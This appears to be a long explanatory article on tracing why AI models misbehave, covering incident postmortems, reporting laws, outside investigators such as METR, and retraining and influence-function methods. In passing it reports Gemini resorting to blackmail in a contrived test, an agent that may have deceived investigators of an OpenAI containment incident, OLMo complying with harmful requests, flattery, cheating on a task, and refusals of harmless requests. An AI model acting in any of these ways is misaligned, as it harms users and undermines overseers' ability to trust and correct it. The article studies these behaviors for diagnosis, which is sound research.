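Software companies use a similar but less formal system, the *blameless postmortem*. The people who write one assume that their colleagues acted sensibly on what they knew, and ask what in the system allowed a mistake to do damage. Anthropic invoked this tradition in July when it said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although a partner had built the tests. Babuschkin's remarks, by contrast, blamed a former OpenAI employee. A blameless review of the February incident would have focused on the reviewers' oversight, and might have made the May incident less likely.

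When nobody outside the developer takes part, a review that avoids blaming people can also omit their decisions, even when those decisions are among the causes. Anthropic's September assessment avoided this by describing the choice between two versions of Mythos 5, and the reasons for it, without naming who made it.

A law that copied aviation's legal protection and kept AI postmortems out of court would be a mistake unless it also gave investigators a right to the evidence. Companies would otherwise gain the protection without the scrutiny that justifies it. The NTSB can take custody of wreckage and flight recorders and issue subpoenas, but an AI developer holds the model, logs and training data, and usually decides who sees them.

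### What incident-reporting laws ask about causes

Three recent sets of rules require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, but only the European set calls for a root cause.

| Rules | Deadline | What the report must say about the cause | Who can follow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies choose to sign | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; a final report within 60 days of resolution | A root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the harm and the factors behind them | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and appoint experts to evaluate a model |
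| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short, plain description of the incident | The state's emergency services office receives reports; the attorney general can sue over violations |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | A short, plain description of the incident | A state office receives reports; the attorney general can sue over violations |

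The European wording mentions the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed. A developer could arguably satisfy it by naming a prompt and a broken filter, without asking what in training made the model respond as it did. In the Anthropic case, that would mean stopping at the July account.

The rules also apply only to serious events. California's law mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so Grok's posts about Hitler probably would not have qualified, and a verbal tic never would. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so an outside researcher who wants to score an auditing method will rarely learn anything from them, although the state will publish anonymized summaries.

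### What outside investigators can check

For now, most outside checking depends on voluntary agreements with companies. According to METR, an investigator trying to find a root cause needs to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. The Decoder reports that, for the most thorough investigations, METR would add training experiments that leave out part of the data.

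Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They looked mostly at one week in July, though OpenAI had seen warning signs in May. With more than 70,000 messages and files to read, they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the incident. They doubted that this agent had deceived them but could not rule it out. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and how they reasoned, but it cannot show which part of their training was responsible.

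Anthropic has offered more in its agreement on the Claude incidents, which gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period in question and lets employees share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the wider arrangement and the questions it raises about METR's independence, since a reviewer who works like an employee still needs the company's permission.

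The terms of publication matter as much as access. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, but readers had to rely on its restraint. Anthropic could also remove confidential information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but disagreed about a warning threshold the company had set, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

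Even a reviewer with full access needs a definite claim to test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated OpenAI's incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. The same is true of most postmortems. A claim such as "the update caused the posts" is hard to refute. If a developer instead predicted how often Grok would praise Hitler with and without each line of its instructions, a reviewer would have something to measure. US lawmakers proposed a bipartisan bill in July 2026 that would require independent, government-accredited auditors to audit the security of the most powerful models (Reuters, 2026). Such an audit could establish whether a model is secure without explaining why it misbehaved.

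## Comparing training stages and swapping parts of the pipeline

Outsiders can sometimes investigate a behavior's cause without relying on the developer's account. If the developer releases its checkpoints, anyone can run a *checkpoint comparison*, giving each checkpoint the same prompts to see when the behavior appears. Someone with enough computing power can also rebuild the model with one training stage omitted (a *stage ablation*) or with one component, such as the fine-tuning responses, replaced (a *component swap*). All three methods only require counting how often the behavior occurs, so their results do not depend on the auditing method under test.

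Comparing checkpoints and skipping a training stage answer different questions. Suppose a model never flatters users after pretraining but does so in 20% of answers after SFT. The checkpoint comparison shows that SFT, applied to that pretrained model, produced the flattery, but the final model might have flattered users even without SFT, because DPO could have produced the same behavior. Testing this would require skipping SFT and running the remaining stages. Those stages would then start from an unusual model, though, and might go wrong for reasons unrelated to flattery.

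### Measuring a behavior after each stage

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss a training stage that made the behavior worse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 39.0% for the pretrained model to 3.0% after SFT. DPO then raised it, and RL brought it only part of the way back down, to 3.9% for the finished Instruct model.

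The stage that matters most can also change with the size of the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue at each step, of OLMo 2 models writing stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT cut this number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. A developer who studied only the smaller model would have wrongly concluded that SFT had the larger effect in both.

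Even a consistent rise across stages may not explain the behavior that prompted the investigation. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. To look for the source, they examined 12 open checkpoints from five model families. The construction became more common at all seven steps they could measure, five from pretraining to SFT and two from SFT to DPO. In public preference data for the two families with DPO checkpoints, preferred answers were more likely to contain it than rejected ones, which suggests how DPO could have encouraged it.

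However, ten of the 12 open checkpoints used the construction at most about half as often as human writers. The comparison therefore found stages that make the construction more common, but mostly in models that do not overuse it. Peng and colleagues warn that their comparison does not establish which stage or data caused the rise. This is slightly too cautious about the stage, because if a developer trains one checkpoint directly from another, something in the training between them must account for any real difference. But the comparison cannot identify the data responsible, and a single run cannot show whether another seed would give the same result.

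### Teaching a behavior or bringing it out

A training stage can produce a behavior without containing any examples of it. Pretraining exposes a model to a wide range of styles and opinions, and SFT may only lead it to use one of them consistently. An auditor should be able to find examples in the SFT data if SFT taught the behavior, but could find almost none if SFT only brought out something the model had already learned from the pretraining data.

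Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, found a case that is probably mostly bringing out. Asked to name a tree in one word, 105 language models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then put the same questions to successive checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B:

| Checkpoint | Answers matching the 105 models' favorite, across 96 categories | Answers of "serendipity" when asked to pick a word |
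|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23% | 0% |
| After SFT | 54% | 14% |
| After DPO | 58% | 7% |
| After RL | 57% | 2% |

Most of the change came with SFT. Some of it is because a pretrained model continues text and has not yet learned to answer questions, so Parikh also looked at the probabilities the model assigned to about six popular answers in each category. The pretrained model already ranked the overall favorite first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. After SFT the figure was still 68%, but the model gave the favorite a larger share of the probability. This is good evidence that the preferences came from pretraining and that SFT made the model act on them.

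"Serendipity" itself is harder to classify. It appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, which seems too few to teach a habit. But in some of those examples, an invented tool returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often (21 times). These examples are so similar to the test question that a handful might have taught the answer directly. In any case, the finished OLMo model gave the word only 2% of the time, so we can't learn much from its training about why other models give it so often.

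Researchers sometimes use probes to check whether a model already had some information before a training stage brought it out. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 7B recalled information from its prompt. SFT cut failures from 194 in 400 to 58. But a probe could already read the information from the pretrained model's activations with 79% accuracy, and with 95% after SFT. The model apparently learned to use information it already partly represented. Because probes are themselves auditing tools, this evidence should not go into a reference standard for scoring probes.

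### Why chatbots overuse "delve"

Many developers release only a pretrained model and a finished one, so researchers can't tell from comparing them which part of post-training caused a behavior. Research on chatbots' favorite words illustrates this limitation.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had spread rapidly through scientific abstracts since 2020. The words were much rarer in several large collections of human writing than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing the frequencies in its pretraining data. Juzek and Ward could not examine ChatGPT's earlier checkpoints, so they compared the pretrained and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 instead. Human and ChatGPT-written abstracts were about equally surprising to the pretrained version (1.62 and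 1.63), but ChatGPT's were clearly less surprising to the chat version (0.89, compared with 1.05 for human abstracts). Post-training had therefore moved Llama toward ChatGPT's style, but that style has many features besides these 21 words.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the pretrained and finished versions of Llama 3.2 3B complete almost 10,000 medical abstracts, then compared word counts. "Nuanced" had the largest proportional increase, from 0.6 uses per million words in the pretrained version to 51.4 in the finished one. The pretrained model used the word only about once, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the increase is real. Of 32 words that earlier studies had linked to chatbots, 28 became more common.

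Juzek and Ward thought human feedback was the most plausible cause, which for Llama 3 means DPO. They acknowledged that the finished model had also been through instruction tuning, a form of SFT, but argued that nobody had shown that this makes models overuse words. That argument is weaker now that Parikh and Peng's group have both found large changes in word choice at SFT, though in other models.

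Juzek and Ward tested whether human feedback could have this effect. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts of similar length. After excluding careless raters, they found that people preferred the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. This preference is slight, but training could amplify it over many thousands of comparisons. However, when that abstract contained "nuanced", the word that had increased the most, raters preferred it only 46.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may have learned to distrust the word. Human feedback probably contributes to the overuse, but comparing two checkpoints cannot show how much of it came from SFT.

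### Leaving out reinforcement learning

A clean ablation of one training stage requires keeping the other stages the same, which is rarely possible with released models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, six of which had gone straight from pretraining to RL. For most of those six, the RL covered only one kind of task, such as math or code, so they differ from the standard models in their RL as well as in the missing stages.

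Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch. They applied RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL to the same pretraining checkpoints. RL alone often did as well as SFT followed by RL, even early in pretraining. In those cases SFT was not necessary for the final result, but comparing checkpoints from the SFT-then-RL run would have credited SFT with any improvement made during that stage.

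Google DeepMind tried the opposite omission, keeping SFT and leaving out RL, on a commercial model. In 2026, its researchers described the test in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*. They took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, fine-tuned them on Gemini's SFT data, and stopped there. They then compared these models with the versions that Google had released, which had also been through later stages such as RL. The tests covered:

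- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones
- choices in ethical dilemmas, and whether the model seemed to know it was in a test
- cheating on a task that asked the model to make a program run faster
- problem behaviors in responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts

The SFT-only models scored very close to the released ones, which surprised the researchers. RL had little net effect on Gemini's scores on these tests and was evidently not needed to produce them.

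The title is stronger than this evidence supports. In the text, Google DeepMind attributes most of the safety properties to pretraining and SFT combined. The post gives no scores for the pretrained models before SFT, so readers can't tell how much each stage contributed. Pretraining could well matter, since Tice and colleagues found that the effects of changing pretraining data shrink during post-training but do not disappear.

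Other readers questioned what the result implies about RL. One suggested that Google might be bad at using RL to teach safety, in which case RL could matter much more at other companies. Google DeepMind warned against applying the finding to other model families, and said it might not hold for future Geminis. The same reader thought the tests might miss the properties that RL affects. This worry is reasonable because the researchers had reduced Petri's long conversations to single prompts, which cannot reveal habits that develop over many turns. The automated graders also produced many false alarms on the user prompts, which could have hidden a difference between the models.

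RL could also affect a model indirectly, if an earlier model trained with RL wrote some of its SFT examples. This may have happened with OpenAI's goblins.

### Swapping the teacher

In a June 2026 follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that filtering out the SFT examples that show an unwanted behavior often works surprisingly poorly at removing it, and tried to find out why. Filtering should work if the model picks up the behavior during SFT. The researchers studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT. It expresses *negative emotion* when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarizes documents from that year (*date confusion*), and sometimes resorts to *blackmail* in a highly contrived scenario designed to test for it.

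They treated fine-tuning as a combination of three replaceable parts: the pretrained model, the prompts and the responses. They used Olmo 3, which did not show the traits, for the alternative parts. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, collected responses from several teacher models, and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

| Pretrained model | Prompts | Responses | Result |
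|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini's | Gemini's | All three traits |
| Gemini | Olmo's | Written by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Date confusion and blackmail remained; negative emotion fell |
| Gemini | Olmo's | Olmo's original data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Date confusion and blackmail did not persist; negative emotion was similar to the row above |
| Olmo | Olmo's | Olmo's original data | None of the traits; less negative emotion than in the row above |

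The second and third rows differ only in the responses, so the responses must explain the difference in date confusion and blackmail. Results with two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, support this, since the students' scores broadly followed their teachers'. Negative emotion hardly depended on the teacher, but it fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's. The last two rows show that the pretrained model mattered too.

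These results helped the researchers narrow down their seven hypotheses about why filtering fails:

| Hypothesis | What the swaps suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter, and the model generalizes from them | Still possible |
| *Subliminal learning*: a model picks up traits from unrelated text written by a model with the same starting parameters | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting parameters |
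| Pretraining teaches a "Gemini" persona, and SFT tells the model that it is Gemini | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits responded differently |
| The model infers from the remaining examples what sort of assistant it is, and that sort has the trait | Still possible |
| The SFT prompts do not cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion |
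| Some prompts have odd effects even with good responses | Possible for negative emotion |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

The researchers then swapped smaller groups of responses. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses, Gemini's or Olmo's, mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to cause date confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. But when they dropped either group of prompts and kept Gemini's other responses, the corresponding trait hardly changed.

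Swaps and deletions give different answers because deleting an example only removes what it taught, while swapping it also adds a new example, which may teach the model to do something else, such as accept the date. Gemini's date-related responses were therefore enough to cause the confusion but not necessary, since the other Gemini responses could cause it without them. Olmo's date-related responses could prevent it. A developer could fix the problem better by rewriting the examples than by deleting them.

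Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini passes on blackmail because it passes on a tendency to role-play. The evidence for this is weaker, because almost every group of responses the researchers swapped affected blackmail. Even Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts, chosen because one of the models had refused them, increased it. The researchers also acknowledge that the reason Olmo doesn't blackmail anyone is probably that it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the version of Gemini trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, and was the least likely to take it when it did.

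Date confusion may also be less specific to Gemini than the comparison suggests. A reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test in which Google's open Gemma models did not show much more doubt about the date than Alibaba's Qwen did.

A student model can show a trait more or less strongly than its teacher. Gemini's students were less confused about dates than their teachers but more prone to blackmail. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) found a similar mismatch in ability. Students reasoned at roughly the same length as their teachers, but the best teacher, which scored 27.0 on the benchmark, produced the worst student, which scored 19.7. An auditor therefore cannot confirm that a behavior came from a teacher just by checking that the teacher has it.

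### Crossing pretrained models with fine-tuning data

Pairing every version of one component with every version of another lets researchers compare the components' effects. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports using this approach to study 32 cognitive biases, which are patterns of irrational judgment. One is anchoring, where asking someone whether they would allocate more than 74% of a budget affects how much they then choose to allocate. The researchers scored each bias by comparing a model's answers with and without the misleading element.

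One study fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. It used three seeds for each combination, making 12 models. If the biases came from the instruction data, they should be similar in models fine-tuned on the same dataset, and if they came from pretraining, they should be similar in models that started from the same pretrained model.

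Itzhak and colleagues compared the two groupings using a *silhouette score*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Pretraining mattered more than the choice between these two datasets. But 0.104 is a low score, and the groups overlapped considerably, so the researchers overstate the result when they say that models "overwhelmingly" keep their pretraining biases.

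Their method may also have weakened the influence of the instruction data. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned, which makes this less of a concern. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two models before fine-tuning.

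Research on political values seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two datasets and tracked their answers to 550 questions about contested topics. WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised one Llama model's rate of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised it by only 1 point and instead made supportive answers 15 points more common. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

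The two studies are compatible because a swap measures only the effect of the difference between two versions of a component. WildChat and Alpaca differ greatly in the stances they take, while Tulu-2 and Flan may differ very little in anything that affects anchoring. If so, swapping Tulu-2 and Flan would have little effect even if instruction data could change the bias a great deal.

Bhatia and colleagues showed this with preference training. Two standard preference datasets barely changed the models' values, but the preferred and rejected responses in those datasets took almost the same stances. When the researchers made pairs with opposite stances, DPO changed the models' answers substantially. Gemini's similar scores with and without RL could likewise mean that Google's RL data had little to do with safety, rather than that RL can't affect safety.

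### Why stage effects do not add up

In the same experiments, DPO greatly strengthened a supportive stance that SFT had already made common, but moved the model only part of the way toward an opposing stance that SFT had left rare. The effect of DPO thus depended on the earlier SFT stage, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

Interactions are to be expected from the formula for reward-based training, in which a reward multiplies the probability a response already has. Suppose an SFT dataset raises a model's rate of flattery from 1% to 10%, and RL then multiplies the odds of flattery by ten. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.) The four possible combinations are:

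| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without the SFT dataset | 1% | 9% |
| With the SFT dataset | 10% | 53% |

The dataset alone adds 9 percentage points, and RL alone adds 8. Together they add 52, which is 35 more than the sum of their separate effects.

In a checkpoint comparison, SFT would account for the first 9 points of the increase in flattery and RL for the other 43, or 83%. In an ablation, however, omitting the SFT dataset from the full pipeline lowers flattery by 44 points, and omitting RL lowers it by 43. Each therefore seems responsible for more than 80% of the increase, and the two effects add up to 87 points, although the whole increase was only 52.

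Each of these figures is correct for the pair of models it compares, so an auditor who reports that RL caused 83% of the flattery has given only one of several correct answers. Running all four combinations would reveal the interaction but require more training runs. Four optional stages would make 16 combinations, before repeating any of them with different seeds.

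## Retraining without the suspected data

Comparing and swapping training stages might show that a behavior comes from a model's preference data. But that data can contain hundreds of thousands of examples, and a developer who wants to fix the next model needs to know which ones cause the behavior. Counterfactual retraining repeats the training with only the suspected examples changed. It comes closer than any other method to measuring the effect, as defined earlier, of a set of training data.

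### The protocol

1. Fix the measure of the behavior, which is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the responses. To avoid double dipping, these prompts should differ from any that help to choose the suspects.
2. Choose the suspected examples, using a keyword search, a probe, a hunch or anything else.
3. Remove or alter them.
4. Retrain from the last checkpoint before the model saw the data in question, with the same settings and the remaining data in the same order.
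5. Retrain twice more from that checkpoint, once on the untouched data and once after removing equally many examples at random.
6. Test all the retrained models on unrelated tasks to check that their general ability is intact.

The rerun with unchanged data is necessary because retraining does not exactly reproduce the original model. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of pretraining from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute this to dividing the work among many processors. A developer who compared the retrained model only with the released one could mistake this variation for an effect of removing the data. The number of reruns needed depends on how much the behavior varies between them.

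Removing random examples controls for the side effects of having less data, such as shorter training. The random examples should resemble the suspected ones in ways that might affect the result. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) matched each suspected sentence with a random one of the same length and with similarly common words.

The check on general ability catches models that have stopped misbehaving only because they no longer work properly. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a cheap version of Olmo 3 after removing examples that a probe had linked to a habit of citing ethical frameworks. The habit became much less common, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant. On all the other behaviors they measured, it also scored like a model that had not been fine-tuned.

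### Removing, relabeling and rebalancing

The choice in step 3 determines what the experiment tests. Removing examples tests whether the behavior would have appeared if the developer had never used them.

Relabeling keeps the prompts but reverses the lesson. In preference data, this means marking the rejected response as preferred and the preferred one as rejected. Like the response swaps in the Gemini experiments, this also adds a new lesson, so its effect has two parts:

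*effect of relabeling = effect of removing the examples + effect of adding them back reversed*

Relabeling the suspected examples will often reduce a behavior more than removing them does, but only removal measures how much they contributed to the original model's behavior.

Rebalancing keeps the suspected examples and adds examples of the right behavior in similar situations. This tests whether other data can counteract the suspected examples. It may be the most practical fix if the model also learns something useful from them, but it is the weakest evidence about the cause because, like Anthropic's fix for the "Jones Foods" problem, it would probably work wherever the behavior came from.

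### How OLMo 2 learned to comply with harmful requests

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire applied the protocol to the harmful compliance that OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO. The behavior appeared when a harmful request came with a formatting instruction. One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The SFT checkpoint refused all 100 times, while the DPO checkpoint complied 95% of the time. Without the word limit, both checkpoints always refused.

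The Allen Institute had automatically produced the DPO data, which consisted of 378,000 pairs of responses. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred response, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. If GPT-4o sometimes gave its top grade to an answer that followed detailed instructions for an offensive task, that answer became the preferred one without anyone having to decide that OLMo should comply with harmful requests.

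To choose the suspected data, the researchers began with 150 prompts that elicited the behavior. They averaged the difference in activations between the DPO checkpoint's responses and the SFT checkpoint's refusals. They then ranked the preference pairs by how closely the activation difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched the direction of that average. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an objectionable request, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the rejected response refused.

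They then edited the data, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and measured harmful responses to 120 different prompts taken from real chatbot conversations. They also ran both controls. The reductions below are relative to a rerun on the unmodified data.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses | Share remaining | Effect on math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | 37% | None noticeable |
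| Swapped the labels on those pairs | 78% | 22% | Slight drop |
| Dropped all pairs involving any of four source models | 84% | 16% | No significant change |

The first row is strong evidence that these pairs, about 8% of the data, caused most of the behavior. But the edited models refused harmless requests slightly more often, so greater general caution may explain a small part of the reduction.

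Swapping the labels taught the model to refuse, which reduced compliance by a further 15 percentage points. Goodfire suggests that the data contained systematically mislabeled pairs, and the top-ranked examples support this. The larger reduction adds little support, because training on 30,000 examples that favor refusal would probably have reduced compliance whether or not the pairs were mislabeled.

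The 84% isn't a like-for-like comparison, even though it looks like the best result. The researchers dropped every pair in which one of the four models had written either response. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the data, or nearly 140,000 pairs. A fair control would drop four models at random. Each of the four ways the researchers tried of ranking the data also picked out a different set of four models, so the experiment does not show that any particular model caused the behavior.

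The ranking probably missed some of the pairs responsible for the 37% that remained after the first change. Other pairs may each have contributed too little for any ranking to distinguish them from harmless ones. Pretraining and SFT could also have contributed, and this experiment could not remove their influence because every retrained model started from the same SFT checkpoint.

A behavior need not weaken in proportion to the data behind it, so we can't conclude that 37% of the responsible pairs were still in the data. Rosser and Lee showed this with a planted behavior. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. When they removed a random half of the mixture, including half of the bad advice, the rate fell only to 13.9%.

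OLMo's preference data also contained pairs that trained the opposite behavior, with a refusal as the preferred response. The 63% is therefore the effect of one group of pairs given the rest of the data. A reference standard could list pairs that reward compliance with objectionable, detailed requests as the main cause of this behavior, but not the only one.

### How 250 examples taught Tülu 3 to deny true facts

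Murray and colleagues found a much smaller set of suspect examples. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he hadn't. The SFT data includes a dataset called CoCoNot, whose roughly 11,000 prompts teach the model to challenge users' mistakes. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correctly deny it. The model seems to have learned to deny the premise of any question in this form.

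These 250 examples make up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's SFT data. To test their effect, the researchers ran a *dose sweep*, training a series of models on different numbers of them and measuring how often each model rejected true claims. Models trained on fewer of the examples did so less often. A dose sweep is more convincing than a single removal because chance differences between runs are unlikely to correlate with the dose. It can also show how many examples a model needs to learn a behavior.

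They combined the sweep with rebalancing by adding different numbers of questions about real inventions, with correct answers. The model then also rejected true claims less often. Rebalancing is more informative than usual here because it supports a specific explanation, which is that the model had seen many false claims in this format and too few true ones, and so learned to treat the format itself as a signal to disagree.

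In a further sweep, the researchers left out the rest of CoCoNot. The model rejected true claims less often overall, which suggests that a general tendency to disagree was adding to the effect of the 250 examples. All the models in this comparison still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so they kept the skill the examples were meant to teach.

Murray and colleagues describe this as an interaction between datasets, but a lower overall rate is also consistent with two causes whose effects simply add up. Either way, an auditor who blamed only the 250 examples would miss part of the cause.

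The researchers did not rerun RL on the edited models. The released Tülu 3 went through DPO and RL after SFT, so the experiment establishes a cause of the behavior only in the SFT model. Tülu 3's other quirks generally survived later training, but some grew stronger and others weaker in ways the researchers could not predict. The 250 examples are therefore very likely a cause of the released model's behavior too, but the size of their effect on it is unknown.

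A second experiment shows the advantage of altering examples instead of removing them. Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from the responses and left the math in place. Models trained on the edited data never used the phrase. Deleting the examples would also have removed a lot of math training, which could have changed the model in other ways.

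Removing a suspected cause from the training data does not always change the behavior. When Rosser and Lee stripped all the bold formatting from their fine-tuning data, the model used bold just as often. It may have already learned to use bold in midtraining, in which case removing the formatting from only one stage's data would not be enough.

### Rewriting pretraining documents

The documents responsible for a behavior are harder to find in pretraining data, where one fact or attitude may appear in thousands of documents. Nadkarni and colleagues propose a general method in which researchers select test questions that elicit the behavior, find the documents that might have caused it, rewrite or replace those documents, and repeat the part of pretraining that included them. This requires the developer's checkpoints, the exact order of the data, and the *optimizer state*, a record of recent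 parameter updates used to compute the next one.

One study tested this kind of retraining on early checkpoints of OLMo 2, using simple facts such as the capital of France. The researchers selected facts that the model had just learned and replaced every recent document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". These made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. After retraining, the model got fewer of these facts right, while its accuracy on other facts hardly changed. When the researchers instead moved such documents to an earlier point in training, the model learned more of the facts early.

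Even after these replacements, the model's accuracy was 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer. The model failed to learn the facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned *either* half of a fact, which was 17% to 44% of the data. Documents mentioning both halves are therefore one cause among several. The model may also have learned from earlier data or by combining documents that each contained part of a fact.

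In another test, the researchers changed only a few words. Early OLMo 2 checkpoints were better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype for a profession. The researchers found documents mentioning these professions and swapped the gender of the pronouns, which reduced the bias. The result of such a small edit is easy to interpret because the rest of the document stays the same, but the edit may be too small to have a measurable effect. Replacing many documents has a larger effect, but also changes the mixture of topics and how often other words appear.

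These experiments covered only 150 to 500 steps near the start of pretraining. A model that fails to learn a fact in that window might easily learn it later, so the results are better evidence of how learning happens than of why the finished model behaves as it does.

### Influence functions

Retraining tests one group of examples at a time. To measure the separate effect of each of a million examples, a developer would have to retrain a million times. *Influence functions* estimate all of these effects from a single trained model. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Dai and colleagues use, the estimate is

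*f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ*

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *θ₋ᵢ* for the parameters it would have had without example *i*, and *N* for the number of training examples. The function *f* measures the behavior. It must change smoothly with the parameters, so researchers use something like the probability of a flattering answer instead of a count of flattering answers. The left side is therefore the change in behavior from removing one example. The right side has three ingredients:

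- *gᵢ* is the direction in which changing the parameters would most quickly increase the model's error on example *i*.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error on all the data curves as the parameters move in each direction.
- *q* describes how the behavior responds to a small change in each parameter.

Without example *i*, training no longer penalizes errors on it, so the parameters shift somewhat in the direction of *gᵢ*. Multiplying by *H⁻¹* makes this shift small in directions that would greatly increase the error on other examples, and larger in the rest. Multiplying by *qᵀ* then converts the shift into a change in behavior.

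Suppose a model has one parameter, whose value is the average of its data. The data are ten numbers with an average of 5, and one of them is 14. For this model, the formula reduces to (average − removed number)/*N*, so it predicts that removing the 14 will change the average by (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9. The remaining nine numbers actually average 4, a change of −1. The formula gives a close estimate without recalculating the average.

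The influence formula is less reliable for language models because it assumes that the error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is true of a neural network. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret influence as the trained model's sensitivity to giving an example slightly more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining would do. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since it would have a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

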